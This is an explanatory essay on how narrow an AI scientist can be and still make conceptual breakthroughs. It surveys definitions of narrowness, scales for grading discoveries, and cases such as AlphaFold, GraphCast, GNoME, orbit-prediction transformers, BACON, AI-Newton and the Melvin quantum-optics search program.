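# How narrow an AI scientist can be and still make conceptual breakthroughs

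## What counts as narrow, and what counts as a conceptual breakthrough

An AI scientist is an AI system that does some of the work of scientific research, such as predicting the result of an experiment, planning a project or writing it up. Some of these systems are specialised, which means they learn from one kind of data to do one kind of task. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, cannot summarise an article. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad collections of text, code and other data, and can attempt most intellectual tasks.

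The difference matters mainly for safety. A general model that is good at research may also be good at breaking into computers or manipulating people, while a protein predictor can do neither. An AI that could make scientific breakthroughs but do little else might therefore provide the benefits of automated science at lower risk. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) set out roughly this plan for Microsoft's AI division. Its systems would be far better than people within a domain such as medical diagnosis, but would have limited autonomy to avoid the "uncontrollable risks". Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a long essay against building superhuman general AI, argues that controllable tools would bring almost all the benefits, but concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. Under its proposal, human scientists would still do most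 of the thinking, with better instruments.

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea, principle or mathematical language that reorganises a field and that people can reuse on other problems. Neither text settles whether a restricted system could itself produce one. Answering that requires sharper definitions of both "narrow" and "breakthrough".

### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and the training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from people who rate the answers, but for mathematics and code it often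 comes from an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, calls training with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A scorer is an automatic procedure that grades a candidate answer or decides whether it is correct. Scorers are useful after training too, because a program can generate thousands of candidates, keep the best and build on them. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, point out that AI discovery has advanced fastest where scoring is automatic and takes few resources, as in code, mathematics and algorithm design.

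Mathematics has an unusually good scorer in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean rests on a correspondence between proofs and programs. A mathematical statement works like a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. The user types a series of steps, Lean turns them into a single program, and a small trusted component called the kernel checks the result. The check does not measure whether a theorem was worth proving, but an accepted proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, provided the formal statement means what its author intended.

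An agent is a model that runs in a loop, planning, using tools and responding to the results. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investment, where a language model can describe a strategy, while an agent can carry out the trades.

### Four respects in which a system can be narrow

The word "narrow" has no agreed definition. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. But the same report classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to tasks like finding where small molecules bind. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images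 or video from text. A structure predictor would probably fail that test. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model that passes the test but can only transcribe speech is still not general-purpose.

The word "narrow" covers four different restrictions. A system can be narrow in its training data, in the task people give it, in the actions it can take, and in whether it pursues outcomes over many steps or only returns an answer. These restrictions vary separately. For example, an agent with few tools may still work on its own for days. *How are AI agents used?* distinguishes an agent's tools from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it, and from the complexity of the goals it can pursue, which depends on its memory and the underlying model's skill.

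Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a similar scheme with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They also grade generality in five steps and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), criticise an earlier scheme that offered only "narrow" and "general". None of their dimensions covers training data. This is a serious gap for the safety question, because training largely determines what a system could do if somebody lifted all the other restrictions.

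Here is how three systems compare:

| System | Training data | Task | Actions | Pursues outcomes over many steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Protein sequences and structures | Predict a shape from a sequence | Return a set of coordinates | No |
| General model used only to write Lean proofs | Broad text and code | Write proofs | Edit proof files and run the checker | Yes, until Lean accepts the proof |
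| Agent with internet access | Broad text and code | Whatever the user asks | Browse, run code, send messages, buy things | Yes |

Lean provers like the one in the middle row already exist. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connects Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to software for working with Lean. The system used no extra training, and it can switch to a better underlying model when one appears. *Beyond the Library* (2026) names another prover built the same way, Agentic Proof Automation. General models can do much of this work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude took eleven days and about fourteen million lines to complete the Fermat project, an effort to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

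A prover of this kind has a narrow use but broad training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, filters and web access. In the Lean case, the restrictions are part of the system. Whoever controls that software can connect the same model to a browser and give it an unrelated task, leaving the model's safety training as the only restriction. A protein predictor could not write a phishing email with any software around it, because it was not trained on language.

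Narrow training restricts a model more firmly than narrow use does. It may also limit discovery more, if new ideas depend on knowing about many things. Narrow use keeps all of that knowledge available and relies on external restrictions to confine the model. The distinction matters when interpreting reports that a narrow AI made a discovery. The Fermat project, for example, is evidence about what general models can do, even though the job was confined to Lean.

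*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sorts systems into six levels of autonomy. A level 0 tool performs only the calculations someone requests, a level 1 system handles one bounded task, and a level 5 system picks important problems, creates new concepts and runs long research programmes without human intervention. The paper recommends reporting autonomy separately from generality and from the importance of the discoveries. That is sensible, but its definition of level 5 doesn't keep them separate, because it includes creating new concepts. A system that did one bounded task for a human team could in principle produce a new concept, and none of the levels describes that combination.

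### Grading discoveries

Using a separate scale for the discoveries avoids this. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A is a new solution, prediction or device, such as the transistor. Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which fitted the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations very well but did not supply the principle behind the pattern. Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus, which Newton's physics needed and which people have used ever since on problems unrelated to planets.

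Whether a discovery is a conceptual breakthrough depends on the result, whatever the discoverer believed at the time. Shalyt and colleagues note that Kepler thought he was doing "celestial physics", a search for real explanations. James Clerk Maxwell reached the equations of electromagnetism with the help of imaginary mechanical vortices, which physicists later discarded while keeping the equations. On this view, a discovery counts if it compressed more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful structure.

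Some work is hard to place in a single category. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is plainly category C. The Schwarzschild metric is one particular solution of its equations, which makes it closer to category A, yet it revealed black holes and horizons and changed how physicists understood the theory. This exception is important for AI because a machine that only solves equations might still change a field once people work out what its solution means.

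Shalyt and colleagues extend the scheme to mathematics. They put individual formulas for π and e in category A, the theory of continued fractions that covers many of these formulas in category B, and conservative matrix fields, a recent framework that unifies them, in category C. Biology fits the scheme less neatly, because Darwin's natural selection reorganised the subject without new mathematics and so has to qualify as a principle.

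For AI, the survey lists protein folding and weather prediction under category A, a formula for the concentration of dark matter under category B, and only a question mark under category C. The survey dates from July 2026 and concentrates on physics, so it does not cover the mathematical results of the following autumn.

### Setting a problem and solving it

Categories A to C describe the result but not how much of the work the machine did. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, address this by splitting science into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, a scientist has already specified a function to optimise. For protein structures, as in AlphaFold, that means an input (the amino acid sequence), an output (the three-dimensional shape) and a measure of how far the output is from the truth. The easy problem may take a huge amount of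 engineering to solve, and is easy only in the sense that everyone knows from the start what a better answer would be.

The hard problem is choosing which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it should satisfy. Scientists often revise both choices halfway through, when a theory turns out to contradict itself or to explain more than they expected.

Their example of oxygen shows the difference. Chemists in the 18th century knew that lead gained weight when they heated it slowly, which was hard to square with their theory that a substance called phlogiston left the metal. Chemists on the European continent did not think air could combine chemically with other substances, and they did not routinely measure the air around a reaction, so the weights they added up seldom balanced. Antoine Lavoisier brought air into chemistry, compared the total weight of the materials before and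 after, and looked for a consistent set of equations. There was no well-defined problem to solve until he made those changes.

Two centuries after Lavoisier, a program called STAHLp "discovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury and its oxide. Its programmers had picked these two relevant facts out of many conflicting ones, allowed a gas to count as an ingredient, and required the equations to balance. Battleday and Gershman argue persuasively that the programmers had therefore given it most of Lavoisier's achievement in advance.

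The historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, from revolutionary science, in which they replace the framework after a crisis. Battleday and Gershman argue that this distinction does not match the one between the easy and hard problems, because a first-year graduate student choosing a topic is doing normal science but already faces the hard problem.

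An AI that reliably chose good modest questions would therefore have made progress on the hard problem without starting a revolution. Battleday and Gershman judged in 2024 that even this was out of reach, but they were considering systems older than today's research agents.

### Three questions for any AI discovery

Given these distinctions, we can ask who posed the problem in each case, whether the new idea can be stated in words, and whether it has been reused elsewhere.

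None of them takes into account how much the discoverer understood. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, give a good reason for leaving that out. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a regular bit of "scruff" in the output of a radio telescope. She could not explain it, and senior colleagues helped to establish that it came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. She is still rightly credited with the discovery. Duede and Friedman conclude that broad knowledge of a field is not essential to discovery, and they credit an AI system with discovering a better rule for packing items into bins. If they are right, narrow systems can make discoveries. The pulsar case is weaker evidence that such systems can make conceptual breakthroughs, because Bell Burnell revealed a gap in what astronomers knew, and filling it took people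 who knew a lot of astrophysics.

**Who posed the problem?** This includes who chose the scorer, because choosing a scorer means deciding what a good answer looks like. A person may have posed the problem even when an AI produces a spectacular result. Shalyt and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI model that disproved the planar unit-distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The answer to an old conjecture may still contain new ideas, which need to be judged separately from the result.

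One test of a conceptual breakthrough is whether the new idea can be stated in words. The test comes from RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), which contrasts black-box computation with an idea that, once explained, makes a person say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. Accurate predictions alone fail the test, however useful they are. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems might come to rely on new mathematics that they can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. The test would miss such a discovery, but it would still correctly show that human scientists had not gained a concept they could use.

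**Has it been reused elsewhere?** Cao and Yang offer a way to make this precise. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a problem f that a searcher can find within a fixed budget, using the existing vocabulary. Let L′(f) be the same length after someone adds a new concept c, and let L(c) be the cost of defining that concept. The concept earns its place if

L(c) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f),

where the sums run over a whole family of problems. A definition that takes 50 lines and saves 10 lines in each of six proofs has paid for itself; one that helps with a single proof has not. Cao and Yang add a second condition, that some problems with no findable solution before the concept have one afterwards. (Taken literally, this makes the right-hand side infinite, so the comparison of lengths really matters only for the problems that people could already solve.)

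A scorer written before a concept exists can measure progress only on problems that people could already state, but much of the concept's value may lie in problems that nobody could state without it. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. The value of entropy and the gene became clear through later theories, experiments and technologies, and no test available when people first proposed them would have shown how valuable they were. When an AI result is only a few months old, it will often be too early to answer the third question.

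## Systems that predict without explaining

The most restricted AI scientists in wide use are predictors. A predictor takes a description of something, such as a protein's chemical sequence or today's weather, and returns an answer that researchers would otherwise have to measure or compute slowly. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) completed in 2020. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

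### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

The program first searches databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up. It then looks for positions that change together. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 makes the fold less stable, unless another mutation reverses the charge at position 80. Over millions of years, the two positions will therefore tend to change as a pair. A correlation between them is evidence that they are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

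AlphaFold 2 stores this evidence in two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. The network refines the tables over 48 rounds, using each to update the other. If position A is near B and B is near C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so each update to a pair also takes into account how both positions relate to a third.

The last stage turns the tables into three-dimensional coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, places all the pieces at a single point, and moves them into position in eight steps. The whole network then runs several more times, with its previous output as an additional input. The network also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

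DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. It had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure, which reflects how many amino acids are close to their true positions. Its typical error along the backbone of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

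AlphaFold 2's successors predict more than the structures of single proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein. A public database offers AlphaFold 2's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

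Much of this achievement depended on earlier human work. Biologists posed the problem and spent half a century depositing solved structures in a public archive, which held about 170,000 of them when DeepMind trained the system. The organisers of CASP had decided how to measure success, and the idea of inferring contacts between amino acids from correlated mutations was decades old. The system learned the mapping from sequence to shape, which nobody had been able to write down.

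That mapping does not explain how or why a chain folds. A real protein passes through intermediate shapes, often within a fraction of a second, and biologists want to know which ones, what drives each change, and why some chains misfold. AlphaFold 2's eight steps do not trace this path, since they start with every amino acid in the same place, which is physically impossible. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes the system as replacing the step at which understanding would have occurred. Biologists have reused the predicted structures very widely as data, but no new principle of folding came with them.

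### Weather and materials

GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, has a similar division of labour. It takes two snapshots of the global weather six hours apart, predicts the next one, and feeds its predictions back in until it has a ten-day forecast. The whole forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre has run its own machine-learned model alongside its conventional one since 2025.

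Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of air and heat. GraphCast contains no such equations, but it depends on them indirectly because it learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather, which the European centre had produced by combining observations with a physics-based model.

Predictions of new materials raise the further question of what counts as new. Google DeepMind's GNoME, also from 2023, proposes crystals and predicts whether they are stable, meaning they would not break down into other known materials. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones, and the results become training data for the next round. The team reported 2.2 million new crystals and considered about 380,000 of them the most stable.

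In the Asimov Press essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta objects that the vast majority of GNoME's predicted crystals were substitutions within known types of structure, such as swapping one element for its neighbour in the periodic table. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and reported finding no strikingly novel compounds. But the GNoME team counted more than 45,500 atomic arrangements not in earlier databases, and noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

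These claims are largely compatible. A crystal can have a new formula, or even a new arrangement of atoms, without behaving in any way that chemists find surprising. GNoME's scorer measured stability, so there was no reason to expect much surprising chemistry in its output.

### Do accurate predictions uncover the underlying law?

With proteins and weather, it is hard to tell whether a network has missed a simple law, because there may be no simple law to find. Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test, because Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses that Kepler described:

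F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for unseen systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a prediction accounts for, and 1 is the maximum.)

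This shows that the network had at least matched Kepler. In *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an MIT article about the study, Keyon Vafa explains that Kepler's and Newton's models did about equally well at the original task, but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks. The team therefore tested how the network behaved when given something new to learn.

The researchers began with 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the correct answer was a simple function of a planet's state (its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses involved). They trained a copy of the network on each dataset and compared it with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. If the network had organised orbits by Newton's variables, it would have generalised much as the oracle did. Instead it often gave similar answers for very different states and different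 answers for nearly identical ones.

Next they trained the network to predict gravitational forces in our solar system, showing it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor, although an oracle given the true state predicted the forces well.

In a larger test, they trained the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. The search found Newton's law every time for the oracle, but it found five different formulas for the network, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance.

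Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and a bizarre one mostly indicates that the predictions follow no simple rule, so these formulas shouldn't be read as laws stored inside the network. The important finding is that nothing like the true law appeared in any sample. Even when the team tried an easier version, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, the search returned an incorrect formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

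The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which a model produced different wrong laws of gravity for different planetary systems. The 2025 paper had already reported that result. The newspaper report also gives the current view of Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, that AI models cannot yet infer universal laws from sparse data.

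A second experiment in the 2025 paper suggests why good predictors miss the law. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of Othello games, then trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently retained enough information to predict a legal next move, which was all the original training rewarded.

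*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), the follow-up to the orbit study, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented space. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code. Nothing in the initial codes showed that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and the network never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the trained codes, they got an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions inaccurately cannot reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

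Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks more robust, and they then predicted orbits better than the best versions that used bins.

Even so, these networks in effect fitted an ellipse to the previous 100 positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have, rather than using Newton's approach. Their internal activity encoded the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9).

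The researchers then restricted the network to the last two positions. The figures reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason can be seen from a standard approximation for motion over a short time step Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

In this equation, r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration. The network already has the two positions, so it is missing only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are not enough to fit an ellipse, so the network has to calculate something equivalent to the force.

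The networks with longer histories predicted more accurately because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A team choosing between the models on accuracy alone would therefore have discarded the one that represented Newton's force.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that simple restrictions can turn a general type of network into a physicist. That goes somewhat too far. They chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Their simulations also kept the sun's mass fixed, so they did not test whether the network could learn how gravity depends on mass. As they acknowledge, a fully autonomous system would need some further way to extract the law and write it down. (Reading concepts out of trained networks is a research field in its own right.)

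Liu and colleagues showed that the force is present inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use the right variables on a new task. A network could pass the first test and fail the second.

Still, the follow-up weakens the original result as evidence that a network trained only on orbits is too narrow to represent the law. Liu's network was trained on equally narrow data, and restricting the network further helped.

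Broad training also does not guarantee that the best-fitting formula will be the right law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on proposing formulas for scientific data, and scored each formula's fit separately from its recovery of the underlying law. On the Keeling curve, a record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, GPT-5.5 fitted the data better than the reference formula but recovered only the overall trend. On data about how glass and similar materials bend light of different colours, it recovered the full law but fitted the data worse than the reference. On data about how gold absorbs neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula, which included a second peak that was not in the data.

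### How much does the missing explanation matter?

Shalyt and colleagues argue that prominent AI work in physics has moved in the opposite direction from human physics. Human physics began with pattern prediction, such as ancient forecasts of eclipses, then moved to explicit formulas like Kepler's, and finally to theories built on principles. In AI, early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for explicit equations, while the most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, make predictions without providing equations.

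They attribute this to incentives, since predictors are often faster and more accurate when data is plentiful. Following the philosopher Mario Bunge, they worry that a black box has no individual assumptions that anyone could show to be false. Developers can only retrain a black box that fails, whereas physicists can ask which part of a failed theory is wrong, and the answer sometimes leads to a better theory.

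The trend is real, but it holds much better for specialised predictors than for recent AI as a whole. Shalyt and colleagues say that it is not a universal law and that work on explicit equations continues. Their list of AI discoveries includes formulas for particle collisions that language models helped to find, and their survey also mentions autonomous proofs of open questions. These formulas and proofs are explicit, so people can inspect them line by line.

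Djajadikerta uses the invention of radio to show what prediction might miss. By the mid-19th century, physicists had separate laws for various electric and magnetic effects. Maxwell replaced them with a unified theory, which also implied waves that nobody had detected, some of which later made radio possible. Djajadikerta argues that a computer trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the day might have predicted them all perfectly and still never have found radio.

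William Farr's work on cholera in Victorian London shows how a system could predict without explaining. Farr found that deaths fell steadily with height above the Thames, and took this as evidence that bad air collected in low places. The pattern was real, and a modern predictive model could have used it to forecast which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest. But the actual cause was contaminated water. Farr had organised the records around air, so a model that fit them better would still have lacked the data on water.

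Accuracy can also fail to separate two theories. As Djajadikerta notes, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein initially explained the known experiments on light about equally well. Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves, while Einstein dropped it. Einstein's theory proved far more productive, leading among other things to E = mc², but fit to the existing data alone would have given little reason to prefer it. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) therefore treats discovery as a problem of organising knowledge and proposes AI systems built around reusable mechanisms.

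There is also a good case for prediction without explanation. If predictions lead to treatments that work, most people may be content without the explanation. A patient who needs a drug does not need a theory of protein folding, and a ship's captain can use a forecast without knowing how a computer produced it. The Transmitter points out that the main US science agencies receive more than $50 billion a year, compared with about $200 million for the national arts endowment. Taxpayers presumably fund science at this level for its practical benefits rather than for the sake of understanding.

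The essay answers that explanations are useful in situations the data did not cover. The orbit model could predict the motion of planets but could not have guided a rocket to the Moon, because a rocket follows a path that no planet takes, and its engineers need to know the forces along that path. This argument is convincing for spaceflight but less so for protein structure, where evolution has produced many variations on similar shapes and most new requests resemble something in the training data.

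Predictions can also show people where to look for an explanation. In 2024 Victoria Deneke, Andrea Pauli and colleagues used a version of AlphaFold to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, forms a complex with two others already known to be essential. Experiments supported the prediction, and male fish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile. AlphaFold gave the biologists a specific mechanism to test, though it did not explain fertilisation.

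An older example shows both the value and the limits of this kind of help. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts Kepler, who looked for a physical cause of planetary motion, with the 18th-century astronomer Johann Bode, who promoted a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. Bode's pattern had no mechanism, but it implied that there was an undiscovered planet between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers searched for it, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi, who was compiling a star catalogue, came across the dwarf planet Ceres there. But the pattern failed badly for Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 by applying Newton's theory to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

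Predictors and explanations can therefore complement each other, as long as people keep working on the explanations. Some evidence suggests that AI is drawing researchers away from that work. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but their work as a whole covered about 5% less topical ground. The apparent reason is that AI works best on problems with plenty of existing data, but such data can lack the variable that matters, as Farr's did.

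## Programs that search for formulas, designs and algorithms

Some specialised systems return something people can inspect, such as a formula, the layout of an experiment or a piece of code. Most of these systems work by organised trial and error. A generator proposes candidates and a scorer grades them:

1. Start with a few candidates, which can be random or very simple.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep the best.
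4. Make new candidates by changing or combining the ones that remain.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

The approach is much older than language models. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, described discovery as a search, with starting points, operations that turn one candidate into another, and a test for when to stop. One of their programs, BACON, looked for laws in tables of numbers.

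### BACON and Kepler's third law

The first version, BACON.1, relied on one simple rule, which Miller and Banerjee (2025) explain in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*. If two quantities rise together, the program divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. It stops when the result is constant.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to its orbital period, P. The first two columns of numbers below come from The Astrophysics Spectator and use the Earth's distance and year as units. The other columns follow from BACON's rule.

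| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.857 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.002 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant to within 0.2%. This is Kepler's third law, and the program reached it in three steps without any knowledge of astronomy.

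The pattern is harder to find than it looks in the table. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, experimenters gave 14 people the same kind of data without saying what it measured. Four found the law, and one more came close.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, objects that BACON's data already fitted Kepler's laws. The program did not collect observations or separate them from noise. People had also chosen distance and period as the two columns to compare.

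Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, supports this objection with historical detail. BACON.1's original test used three imaginary planets, at distances of 1, 4 and 9 with periods of 1, 8 and 27, and its designers acknowledged that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that the same numbers also satisfy

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5,

and argues that BACON.1 found Kepler's formula instead because its designers had set up the rules to find it. This particular example is weaker than it looks. A quadratic has three adjustable numbers, so one can always be made to pass through three such points, and a fourth planet is enough to expose it. For Mercury, where D is 0.387, the formula gives a year of negative length.

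Heeffer's example from optics is more damaging. A later version, BACON.4, rediscovered the sine law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. But its designers had told it to look at the sines of the angles, which gave away much of the answer. The best-known historical data come from Ptolemy's second-century table for light entering water, where the angle in the water rises by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, with each increase half a degree smaller than the last. A quadratic fits these figures perfectly because they were smoothed by a customary ancient method of constructing tables, so a program fitting them would have found that quadratic instead of the sine law.

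Kepler, who worked from a medieval version of the table, saw that its author had adjusted the numbers to make them orderly. Kepler still never found the sine law. Collins is right that BACON lacked this kind of judgment. But the example shows only that BACON's designers had not programmed it to check whether its data looked suspiciously regular, not that no program could.

### Formula-finders that define their own quantities

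BACON's successors also search for formulas, a task called symbolic regression, but they can choose from many more operations. Shalyt and colleagues note that one of them, AI Feynman, recovered equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. A wider search isn't always better. When Miller and Banerjee rebuilt BACON and gave it 27 noisy measurements of a gas, its formula predicted the true volumes about ten times more accurately than the formula from PySR, a modern program. PySR did better on larger datasets.

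Most such programs look for relations among quantities that people have listed, but some can also introduce new quantities. Later versions of BACON could assign each object a new number, such as a wire's resistance, if that made the data fit a simple law.

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) takes this much further. The researchers gave their program 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes. It started with the objects, their geometry, the settings of each experiment, and positions and times, but had no concept of mass, force or energy.

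In each trial, the program picks an experiment and a few concepts, then searches for a formula that connects them. If some quantity stays constant throughout an experiment, the program stores it as a new concept. If a law that worked elsewhere fails, the program tries to repair it by adding a simple term. For example, it found that the total energy of motion stays the same when balls bounce off each other. That law fails when a spring is involved, so the program added a term for the energy stored in the spring. It then added terms for gravity and arrived at the full law of conservation of energy. On average, it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws, including Newton's second law of motion.

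These are real concepts by the standard of reuse. AI-Newton's general form of Newton's second law is one short line, but the long equation for a ball attached to a spring on a slope follows from it. But the concepts are all rediscoveries. People supplied experiments in which the concepts were bound to be useful, and the rule that a conserved quantity deserves a name, which physicists had learned from long experience.

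AI-Newton found two ways to define mass. One measures how far a ball stretches a spring it hangs from, and the other how fast the ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass. The program is designed to remove duplicates, so when it detected that the two were numerically equal, it kept only one. Einstein treated the same equality as a clue, and it became a starting point for general relativity.

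### How Melvin led to a new idea

The best example of a restricted search leading people to a genuinely useful idea comes from quantum optics. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, wanted to create a particular entangled state of light. Photons are entangled when quantum mechanics can describe them only as a group, so that measurements on them agree in ways that separate descriptions cannot explain. Krenn's target involved three photons with three possible states each:

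|ψ⟩ = (|0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2⟩)/√3

The result of measuring any one photon is unpredictable, but the other two will always match it.

Krenn and other students had spent months at a blackboard without finding a way to produce this state, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin and left it running overnight, and by morning it had found a design. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports that the design worked in the laboratory.

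*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) describes how the program Melvin assembles virtual experiments from a toolbox of real components, such as beam splitters, prisms and holograms, and calculates the quantum state each experiment would produce. With 120 choices for each of 15 components, there are about 10³¹ possible arrangements, so Melvin runs quick checks first and completes the slow calculation only for arrangements that pass. Its designers also made the target as broad as they could so that more arrangements would succeed. Melvin adds useful groups of components to the toolbox as single parts, as described in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015).

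Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that Melvin contributed more speed than insight, and that the team could have come up with the design, "but we didn't." His view seems fair for that first design, since people had set the target and supplied the parts.

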